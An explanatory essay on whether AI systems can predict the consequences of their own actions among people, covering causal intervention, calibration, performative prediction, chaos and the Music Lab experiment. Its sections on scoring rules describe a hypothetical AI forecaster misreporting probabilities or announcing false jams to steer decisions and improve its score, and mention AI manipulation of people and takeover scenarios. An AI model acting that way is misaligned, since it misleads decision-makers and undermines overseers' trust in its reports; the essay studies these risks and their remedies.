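# Can an AI System Reliably Predict the Consequences of Its Own Actions in Social Settings?

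## What it means to predict the consequences of one's own action

An own-action forecast is a forecast of what will happen if the forecaster takes a given action. A doctor makes one before prescribing a drug, and a central bank makes one before raising interest rates. AI systems now need them too, because companies run language models as agents that send messages, edit files and spend money on someone's behalf. In a social setting, the consequences depend on how other people interpret or misinterpret the action, what they tell one another, and how they plan around each other. Whether an AI system can reliably foresee those consequences depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "foresee" and "reliably" should mean.

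### Seeing an announcement and sending one

Suppose an AI agent in charge of a company's internal communications has drafted a company-wide announcement about the firm's finances and must decide whether to send it (action a). The outcome to avoid (Y) is that rumours of layoffs spread through the staff in the same week.

The agent could base its decision on three different probabilities. P(Y) is the chance that rumours spread in a given week, whatever anyone sends. P(Y | a) is the chance that they spread in a week when an onlooker sees such an announcement go out. P(Y | do(a)), the intervention probability, is the chance that they spread if the agent deliberately sends it. The "do" notation is from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that observing an event gives information about its causes, whereas an intervention overrides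 them.

Some invented records show how far apart these numbers can lie. Over 100 weeks, human managers sent most of their announcements during a crisis:

| Kind of week | Weeks | Weeks with rumours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, announcement | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Crisis, no announcement | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Calm, announcement | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Calm, no announcement | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |

Rumours spread in 21 of the 100 weeks, so P(Y) = 0.21. They spread in 9 of the 24 weeks with an announcement, so P(Y | a) = 0.375, against 12 of the 76 weeks without one, or about 0.16. An agent that compared those last two figures would keep quiet. But crises breed rumours on their own, and two thirds of the announcements went out in a crisis. To get the intervention probability, take the rumour rate after an announcement in each kind of week and weight it by how common that kind of week is:

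P(Y | do(a)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.20

The same sum for silence gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.25. Sending the announcement therefore lowers the risk, even though the risk is higher with an announcement in the raw records. This assumes that crises are the only thing that affects both announcements and rumours. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) contains a medical example of the same reversal, in which the agent sees treatments and outcomes but not the patients' ages.

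An action's effect is the difference between what happens with the action and the baseline, which is what would have happened without it. The five-point drop is the announcement's effect when the baseline is silence. If a manager would have sent the same text to the same readers an hour later anyway, the effect against that baseline is close to zero.

An agent that knows whether the company is in crisis can read the right figures straight from the table. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) states that, in general, P(Y | a) and P(Y | do(a)) are equal when the agent takes the full state of the world into account and nothing unobserved drives both action and outcome. This condition is hard to meet among people, since decision makers often act on things they have told nobody. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, applies the point to markets in which people bet on a company's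 share price on condition that its board fires the chief executive. Traders may think the firing itself would help, but also that it would reveal a vendetta on the board and more trouble ahead, and so bet on a lower price. The economist Robin Hanson had granted in 2013 that hidden information can distort such prices, but he rejects Dynomight's conclusion, arguing that the bets and the decision need only use the same kind of conditional.

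Collecting more observational records is not enough for an agent to predict the effects of its own actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs two models that match in everything an observer could see but differ in what happens when someone intervenes. The agent needs to know the causal structure or run experiments, such as sending announcements in randomly chosen weeks.

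A system trained to continue human records can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each box equally likely to hold the prize. A model learns from the records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in the records P(prize | a) = 1. The model then picks a box without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own pick as evidence, as it would treat the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked. The correct probability, P(prize | do(a)), is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and their remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions. An agent trained on the managers' old emails could make the same mistake by drafting a crisis announcement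 and inferring from the draft that there is a crisis.

### What "reliably" requires

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who forecasts 21% every week is perfectly calibrated on the records above, but gives the agent no information that distinguishes one week from another.

The Brier score reflects this. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The constant 21% forecast scores (0.21 − 1)² = 0.624 in each of the 21 weeks with rumours and 0.21² = 0.044 in each of the 79 weeks without them, which averages to (21 × 0.624 + 79 × 0.044) / 100, or about 0.166. A forecaster who looks only at whether an announcement went out, and answers 37.5% or 16% accordingly, scores about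 0.157.

That second forecaster is calibrated and beats the base rate (the frequency with which the event happens anyway), but it is wrong about whether announcements help or hurt. If the agent starts sending them in randomly chosen weeks, rumours will follow 20% of the time, not the 37.5% it forecast. A good score on past records is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster is reliable. An own-action forecaster is reliable if it is calibrated, is informative beyond the base rate, falls back on the base rate for times too distant to predict usefully, and stays accurate for the actions the agent goes on to choose.

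The last requirement is the hardest to check. An agent that writes twenty drafts of an announcement and sends the one with the lowest forecast risk will tend to pick a draft whose risk it has underestimated. It then learns only what that draft did, so it can't check its forecasts for the other nineteen. Economists meet the same problem in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each available action and a decision maker uses the prices to choose one. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that the future depends on the action selected, which makes forecasts about the other actions difficult to assess. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always choosing the action with the best forecast can reward traders for untruthful forecasts. The remedy it describes is to choose partly at random, so that every action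 has some chance of being selected. The agent in the example would then occasionally have to send a draft that it expects to go badly.

### Why safety proposals need such forecasts

Several proposals for safe AI assume that an AI system can predict the effects of its own actions. An impact measure, which penalises an AI for changing the world relative to a baseline, has to estimate an action's effect to set the penalty. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct, retrain or shut it down without resistance or manipulation, has to recognise which of its actions would manipulate or obstruct them. Other schemes check each action against a world model, a representation used to compute the results of possible actions. They block the action if the result looks harmful, so their reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

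Madapathi tested a check of this last kind in small artificial worlds of 10 or 20 variables. The program simulated each candidate action three steps ahead, discarded those it predicted would cross a safety threshold, and did nothing if none remained. When the program ignored the effects of its actions, it crossed the threshold in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the world. With the true equations but noisy readings of the current state, it did so in 3.7% to 16%. The best learned model closed about three quarters of that gap in the smaller worlds and about three fifths in the larger ones. Even in the smaller worlds, where this model had recovered every causal link without error, the program crossed the threshold noticeably more often with it than with the true equations.

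Those worlds also had no people in them, and people react to forecasts. If the agent's estimate of the rumour risk leaks, the leak may start the rumour. A forecaster who publishes therefore has to look for a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it. Small differences can also grow. One sarcastic reply-all in the first minute might set the tone for a thousand readers, or go unnoticed because everyone is at lunch. Other agents, human or artificial, also predict what the AI will do. Once employees notice that the agent writes mostly when trouble is near, they will read a routine update as a sign of trouble, and the 12.5% in the table's third row will no longer be correct.

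### Are there limits in principle?

The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) that AI will be unable to predict some social outcomes, however much it improves. He says AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the 2008 election, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to missing data, especially about social interactions, rather than to randomness.

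Sunstein explains the mechanism in a lecture on the Blog of the APA, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), drawing on the economist Timur Kuran's work on revolutions. People hide what they want, and each has a private threshold, the number of others who must join before they will. The outcome also depends on who happens to see whom doing what, and when. An algorithm might learn something about hidden wishes, for instance from search queries. But nobody can collect data on chance encounters that have not happened yet, so Sunstein expects this part of the problem to be permanent.

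The main evidence is a contest in which 160 research teams used machine learning and years of unusually rich data to predict how the lives of families with unmarried parents would turn out. The models did "only slightly better" than chance, according to Sunstein's account as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the families. Their findings, as reported in Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life*, suggest that a shortage of data or computing power was not the whole explanation, which is a more pessimistic view than Sunstein's. The contest predates today's language models. The teams also had to predict P(Y), the probability of an outcome, for each family without anyone intervening. Effects can be easier to predict than outcomes. For example, a clinical trial can establish a drug's average effect even when it remains unclear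 which patients will recover.

Sunstein's position is also more moderate than it first sounds. The Blog of the APA lecture praises an algorithm for bail decisions that could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. According to The Regulatory Review, Sunstein grants that a powerful AI with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities even for an outcome in a complex system, but insists that for some problems the range will never narrow much. An accurate range satisfies most of what calibration requires. The remaining dispute is about informativeness, meaning how far a calibrated forecast can depart from the base rate.

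The usual reply is that useful action needs only coarse forecasts. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that arguments from unpredictability would apply equally to humans, who still manage to carry out plans. It also notes that one can often control a system without being able to predict it. For example, rapid vibration will hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaotic motion, predictably upright.

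This argument seems right about effectiveness but much less convincing about safety. Stockfish steers towards one outcome, winning, whereas an impact measure covers everything that changes along the way. The pendulum is also an awkward model, because an agent could improve its forecasts by controlling what its colleagues read to make them more predictable, which is the kind of manipulation that corrigibility is supposed to exclude.

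### Prediction before alignment

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, claiming that predicting what an AI system will bring about is a more basic problem than aligning its values with human ones. They argue that one cannot know that a system is aligned without already knowing what kinds of outcome it will work towards. They reject the objection, already raised by the chess point, that it is enough to know the system's goals. If a goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, one has to predict the behaviour to identify the goal. If training instilled the goal, one cannot be sure which goal the system learned. A robot rewarded for finding a red square in a maze may have learned to seek anything red, and may start painting the floor red once it has access to paint. They add that nobody knows how to hard-wire a goal of the required kind.

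Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the problem has a solution. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation for certain before deliberating. A procedure that predicted the system's safety would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result early, which contradicts the assumption. They acknowledge that this argument rules out only certainty. People often predict their own choices with fair confidence, and the argument still allows a probabilistic forecast of an AI's behaviour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would still want provable error margins on that forecast, which they think no existing method supplies.

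They are concerned with people predicting an AI, but the same problem arises when an AI predicts the world. After the announcement goes out, employees will write back with questions, and whether rumours spread will depend on how the agent answers them. To estimate P(Y | do(a)), the agent must therefore forecast its own later decisions. Madapathi's program avoided this difficulty by simulating one action followed by no others, but an agent that has to keep answering employees cannot do the same.

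## A published election forecast

Predicting the effects of publishing a forecast is one of the simplest cases of predicting the consequences of one's own actions. The forecaster publishes a number, people react to it, and the forecaster has no later decisions of its own to account for. If a newspaper reports that a candidate will get 52% of the vote, some supporters may stay at home because the race looks safe, while undecided voters may back the candidate because they expect a win. To be accurate, the newspaper has to predict how people will vote after reading its forecast.

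### Can a public forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts defeat themselves. His reasoning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount it in *Performative Prediction*, was that a forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the quantity being forecast. Predicting an eclipse, by contrast, does not affect the eclipse. Correcting an economic forecast for the reaction does not obviously help, since people will then react to the corrected forecast.

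Two replies appeared in 1954, one on prices by Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one on elections by Herbert Simon. They showed that forecasters can allow for the influence of their own forecast and still be right, provided that people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

If a forecaster publishes a vote share p for a candidate, the candidate then wins some share f(p). The forecast comes true if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p, and a forecast of that p comes true.

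Suppose a candidate in a two-way race would win 52% of the vote if nobody published anything, and loses 0.3 points for every point by which a forecast puts them above a tie:

f(p) = 0.52 − 0.3(p − 0.5)

A newspaper's forecast of 52% is accurate if kept private, but if the newspaper publishes it, the candidate gets 51.4%. A published forecast p comes true when f(p), the vote share that results from publishing it, equals p. This gives p = 0.67/1.3, or about 51.5%. If the newspaper carelessly publishes a forecast of 57%, so many supporters stay at home that the candidate gets 49.9% and loses.

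The newspaper needs to know f to find the right number, and political scientists disagree on how voters react to polls. The example assumes that a lead costs votes, as it would if voters sympathised with the underdog. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found no underdog effect but did find a bandwagon effect, in which people who learned that a party was gaining became more likely to vote for it. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published work differs on how strong either effect is. If the coefficient in the example is actually +0.3, the forecast that comes true is 52.9%. A newspaper that allowed for an underdog effect and published 51.5% would miss by about 0.9 points, compared with 0.6 points if it had made no correction.

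Trial and error can find a forecast that comes true if voters respond weakly enough to forecasts. Suppose the newspaper could rerun the election, using each result as the next forecast. In the original example, the results would go from 51.4% to 51.6% to 51.5% and settle there. With a coefficient of −1.2, they would go from 49.6% to 52.5% to 49.0% and swing wider each time, even though a forecast of 50.9% would have come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general version of this condition for machine-learning models, under which repeated retraining settles down if the population responds weakly enough to the model.

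John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that the fixed-point theorem Simon used in his existence proof does not apply to discrete things like choices. This seems a minor problem for a large electorate. One voter changes the result by a tiny fraction of a point, so if voters differ in how readily they react to a forecast, some forecast will be right to within rounding error. The objection matters more when a single decision settles the outcome. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

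### When no forecast comes true, and when several do

Suppose everyone in a small town goes to its only bar unless a published forecast gives more than a 50% chance that the bar will be full. Any forecast up to 50% fills the bar, and any higher forecast keeps it empty, so no forecast is correct.

Randomising the forecast fixes this only on average. If the forecaster tosses a coin each evening and publishes either 50% or 51%, the bar is full on half of the evenings, which is within half a point of the average forecast. But anyone who kept a record would notice that the bar is always full after a forecast of 50% and always empty after a forecast of 51%.

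*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes giving a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. In its example, policy-makers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and the distancing then prevents the cases. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the policy-makers do after reading them, because each is an intervention probability, P(Y | do(a)), where a is the policy-makers' action rather than the forecaster's.

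Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only which variables influence which can be sure this approach will work only if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. A government's decision on distancing might be the only route. An election forecast affects the outcome through the decisions of millions of voters, and a forecast conditional on all those decisions would just be a count of the votes.

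When belief feeds on itself, there can be several correct forecasts. Depositors who read that their bank has a 5% chance of a run may leave their money where it is, and the chance stays at 5%. Had they read 95%, enough of them might have rushed to withdraw to make that correct as well. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for a case like this, in which p is the newspaper's forecast and f(p) the resulting probability of a run:

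f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. If a newspaper keeps updating its forecast to the current probability, the forecast will drift down to 10% if it starts slightly below 60%, and up to 90% if it starts slightly above. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Whoever picks the forecast therefore decides, in effect, the likely outcome.

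### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of feedback as performative prediction since 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and three co-authors gave it a formal framework with two standards for forecasts. A forecast is performatively stable if no alternative would have scored better on the outcomes that followed the forecast's publication. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a forecast's expected error on the outcomes its own publication causes.

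In the bank example, all three fixed points are stable, because a newspaper that publishes one of them will find no reason in the results to change its forecast. But none is optimal under the Brier score. The optimal forecast is that a run is certain. Publishing it raises the probability of a run to 94.6%, so the forecast is slightly wrong and almost certainly destroys the bank. Its expected score is still 0.054, better than the 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%.

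Stability is much easier to find and check than optimality. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that a developer can verify stability from the data the current model produced. To verify optimality, the developer would also have to know how people would respond to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

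That can be dangerous in practice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, uses two hospital models as examples. One predicts which patients are likely to die. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct. The other predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. A high score prompts follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the prediction counts as an error. A hospital that judged the models by their accuracy might keep the first, even though it had led to deaths, and scrap the second.

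### Learning from repeated forecasts

The 1954 papers established that correct public forecasts can exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who publishes often enough can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently. The result holds even when the reaction to a forecast is discontinuous, as long as the outcome lies within a fixed range. For example, school counsellors may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some threshold, so that the pupil's real chance jumps at that threshold.

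The method builds on algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to forecasts is a milder version of that opponent. One of these algorithms tracks its past errors and gives more weight to cases similar to the present one. If outcomes tended to exceed forecasts near 40% and fall short of forecasts near 60%, the algorithm looks for a forecast between the two where the errors cancel out, and publishes it. After n rounds the forecaster has n slightly different forecasting rules, and it picks one at random for each new case.

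The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of forecasts, which is as fast as in ordinary statistics. The most basic test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Perdomo's formula requires about 25,000 forecasts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the gap between the two is less than five percentage points. A large online platform could collect that many in a day, but a country that votes every four years would need 100,000 years. The figure is a worst case, and far fewer forecasts might be enough.

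Perdomo also shows that the resulting forecasts can be useless. For example, an event's probability might always be one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one percentage point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is calibrated in the limit. But the event happens half the time and the forecast is always about 50%, so the forecast explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. Publishing 0% instead would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01.

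Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer events as well as predict them. This is right if the goal is a low error, but strange if the goal is to find out whether the event will happen. A forecast of 0% scores well because it makes the event very unlikely, and a forecast of 100% scores equally well because it makes the event almost certain. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the event *should* happen, which the error doesn't measure.

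The guarantee also depends on conditions that many actions among people do not meet:

- **The situation has to recur.** In the basic framework, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the environment has no memory and responds to each model as if it were the first. Real voters who have seen a few forecasts fail will pay less attention to the next.
- **The forecast may affect only the outcome.** Perdomo's proof assumes that the features on which the forecaster bases its predictions stay the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of loan applicants who change their payment patterns to get a better credit score.
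- **Only the forecast outcome counts.** An election forecast could be exactly right about the vote share while also drying up one candidate's donations or lowering turnout in a local race on the same day.

The last of these seems the most serious for an AI that has to predict the consequences of its actions in general, because calibration on one chosen quantity doesn't account for any side effects.

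Even for the chosen quantity, a fixed point does not reveal the forecast's effect. In the election example, publishing 51.5% lowers the candidate's share by half a point compared with silence, but nobody could tell this from the forecast coming true. The forecaster would need to know f for forecasts it never made. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when past data can supply this. If a fixed formula turned each person's features into a forecast, the data generally cannot separate the forecast's influence from that of the features. Some randomness in the forecasts solves the problem, as with the company announcements. Coarse forecasts can also help, because two nearly identical people may fall on either side of a cut-off and receive different predictions. Both approaches need records of the forecasts along with the outcomes,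 which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say would require a change in standard practice. The economist Robert Lucas raised a related difficulty about government policy in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique.

### How rewarding accuracy can reward steering

So far, the forecaster has been someone who tries to be right. An AI system trained to forecast will instead learn to do whatever earns a good score, which can differ from being right.

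Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives someone who cannot influence the outcome the best expected score for reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper, and the logarithmic score is equivalent to the measure of error that developers minimise when they train language models to predict text. Oesterheld and colleagues examined whether proper scoring rules still reward accurate reporting when the forecast influences the outcome. They were thinking of "oracle AI", a proposed kind of safe system that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals in it.

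If the event has probability f once the forecast p is public, the expected Brier score is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The term (p − f)² measures how wrong the forecast is. The term f(1 − f) measures how uncertain the event is, and it remains even when the forecast is perfect. It is largest when the event has an even chance of happening and zero when the outcome is certain. Forecasters can normally reduce only the first term, but one who can influence the event can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable.

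Moving the forecast away from a fixed point almost always improves its expected score. Close to the fixed point, a small move adds an inaccuracy proportional to the square of the move, while the uncertainty falls in proportion to the move. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning if the newspaper publishes 30%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the real chance by two points. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.210. The best-scoring forecast, 23.3%, improves the score to 0.207, but it lowers the candidate's real chance to 28.7% and gives readers a figure that is more than five points too low.

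Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. For response functions drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. In their simulations of 948 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, and errors above 5 to 10% were common. These were toy models with linear responses, so the numbers are only a first indication of how large the problem might be in real forecasting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reached the same basic conclusion with a different model, which also included audits of the forecaster.

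When people act on forecasts, a forecaster can steer them without leaving any trace in its accuracy record. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and therefore announces a terrible jam there. Every driver takes Route B, where the forecaster's prediction is correct, and nobody discovers that Route A would have been clear. Boeken and colleagues also adapt an example from earlier work, in which a decision-maker wants an event to happen and chooses between an action that gives it a 50% chance and one that gives it a 25% chance. An honest forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19. As with the unsent drafts in the announcement example, nobody can check the forecast for the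 rejected action.

### Removing the incentive

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. However, such a rule penalizes errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast this close when there are three or more outcomes, which rules out this remedy for an election with three candidates.

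Boeken and colleagues suggest deducting the uncertainty from the score, so that only the inaccuracy remains and making the event easier to predict no longer brings a reward. The uncertainty has to be estimated from results, and their formula for the Brier score needs at least two outcomes for each action taken after the same forecast, so it would not work for a single election. It also doesn't favor either outcome for the bank, since the forecasts of 10% and 90% would both get a perfect score. Where a decision-maker uses the forecasts, another option is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the better action, but only if someone can judge in advance how good each result would be. Boeken and colleagues also mention a 2025 proposal by Rubi Hudson, in which several forecasters compete and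 one's gain is another's loss, so a forecaster that makes the event easier to predict helps its rivals just as much.

Developers can also change the training so that the system fits the outcomes of its previous forecasts and treats those outcomes as given, instead of looking for the forecast that will score best after people have reacted. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point. Which fixed point it reaches depends on accidents such as where training started. Training no longer rewards the system for aiming for a bank run, but the system may still predict one and thereby cause it.

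The most thorough remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody reads. Oesterheld and colleagues report that most earlier work on AI oracles took this general approach, for instance by asking the system to predict a hypothetical world that its answer cannot influence. A system rewarded this way gains nothing by steering the outcome, but it forecasts the wrong situation. In the election example, it would answer 52%, which is the correct share if no forecast is published, but once the newspaper prints that figure, the candidate's share falls to 51.4%.

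## Pinball, weather and a music market: how small differences grow

In the election example, raising the published forecast by one point changed the vote by only 0.3 points, so a newspaper with slightly wrong figures would still have predicted the result closely. Some systems magnify small errors instead. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present state grows exponentially, until a forecast of the exact state is no more accurate than using the system's long-run average as the forecast. The time this takes is called the predictability horizon.

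### How quickly an error grows

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses pinball as an example of a game where no player, human or artificial, can plan more than a few bounces ahead. In a simplified version, a ball rolls without friction between round bumpers with radius R = 2 cm, spaced L = 5 cm apart. Suppose two balls approach a bumper on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. They hit it at points where the surface directions differ by at least d/R radians, so after the bounce their paths differ by at least twice that angle, 2d/R. By the time the balls reach the next bumper, they are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart. Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five.

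More generally, let δ be the error in the first measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t the error is δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the horizon T is the time at which δe^(λT) = Δ, and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

For pinball, with time counted in bounces, λ = ln 5, or about 1.61. Suppose a player knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, and needs to predict it to within 1 cm. Then Δ/δ = 10⁸ and T = ln(10⁸)/1.61, so the forecast fails after about 11 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would add only about 4 bounces. Even that isn't possible in practice, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain the more precisely its position is fixed.

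The horizon depends on the logarithm of the first error, so halving that error extends the horizon only by the time an error takes to double. The same is true of weather forecasts. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about 10 days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

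### Does chaos limit every intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson dispute the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intellect could calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. Such an intellect, they argue, would need perfect measurements, which physics does not allow. In a chaotic system, even the smallest measurement error eventually grows large enough to ruin the forecast, and no amount of thinking can recover the lost information. They conclude that wherever success depends on such a forecast, skill has a limit that even a superintelligence could not exceed.

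AI Impacts thinks this limit on prediction may apply to people, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. It says errors in chaotic neural activity typically multiply in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon diverge from the original. If so, an AI could not manipulate people by simulating their responses to thousands of messages and sending the one that worked. AI Impacts also dismisses stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes one listener's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that puts the AI in control.

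The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction is impossible and everyone relies on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. But the data would look the same if leaders were chosen partly for charisma and were somewhat less intelligent as a result. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains where chaos matters, but doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

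The earlier objection that people manage to carry out plans in the same world applies here too. AI Impacts grants that its argument might seem to prove too much, since some human behaviour is clearly predictable. It suggests that some behaviour may not depend on the chaotic parts of the brain, that some chaos has predictable averages, and that people can predict each other partly because their brains are built alike. These explanations are reasonable, but they weaken the original claim. If some human behaviour is predictable, chaos theory alone cannot show how close people already are to the limit of prediction, or how much better an AI could do.

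An agent can also choose plans that avoid the unpredictable steps. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim for a ramp that returns it to them, so they rarely need to know where it would be after 12 bounces. Frequent correction also reduces the need for prediction. The agent from the announcement example doesn't have to predict a week of office conversation if it can read the first few replies and post a clarification, but it has to stay involved. AI Impacts makes this point about seeding clouds to control the weather, which would require new adjustments every day as the uncertainty grew. Correction can't help with an action that nobody can follow up, such as leaking a document.

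### Butterflies and the frequency of storms

Probabilities can stay predictable when exact states do not, and this is the most important reply, at least for an agent that needs P(Y | do(a)). *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) imagines a supercomputer that uses data on the atmosphere as precise as quantum mechanics allows to calculate a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a given date next year. Adding a single butterfly could change whether the storm happens. But it would hardly change the 23%, because the forecast already averages over a huge number of possible histories, with millions of other butterflies in them. The butterfly also wouldn't change how often thunderstorms occur, which would take something like a rise in carbon dioxide.

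The butterfly's effect on the probability of a storm is therefore close to zero, even though the weather may soon look completely different with the butterfly than without it. An impact measure that compared the two exact states would have trouble with this. In such a system, an agent's forecasts of the results of its actions can be well calibrated long after the horizon has passed, but they will be close to the base rate.

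Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but name two exceptions. The statistics may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into different long-run patterns depending on how it starts. The bank in the previous section fits the second exception, since a small difference in the first published forecast could decide whether a run became likely.

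Aaronson suspects that brains are more like the bank than like the weather. If one neuron's firing leads someone to make a very bad decision, the rest of that person's life may be different, and the difference doesn't average out. Neuroscience has not yet settled whether he is right. The same question arises for groups of people, in which small early differences may average out or last.

### Eight versions of one music market

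History normally happens only once, so nobody can see how else it might have gone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same small music market several times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

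The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, the eight worlds listed the songs from most to least downloaded.

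To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference between a song's share of downloads in one world and in another, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Luck alone would produce some difference, since a song averaged only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment. They therefore split the independent group at random into two halves, each about the size of a world, and compared the halves in the same way, repeating the split 1,000 times. In both experiments the worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did. Unpredictability was also higher in the second experiment, where the ranking made popularity more noticeable.

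Quality still had some effect on a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent group. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

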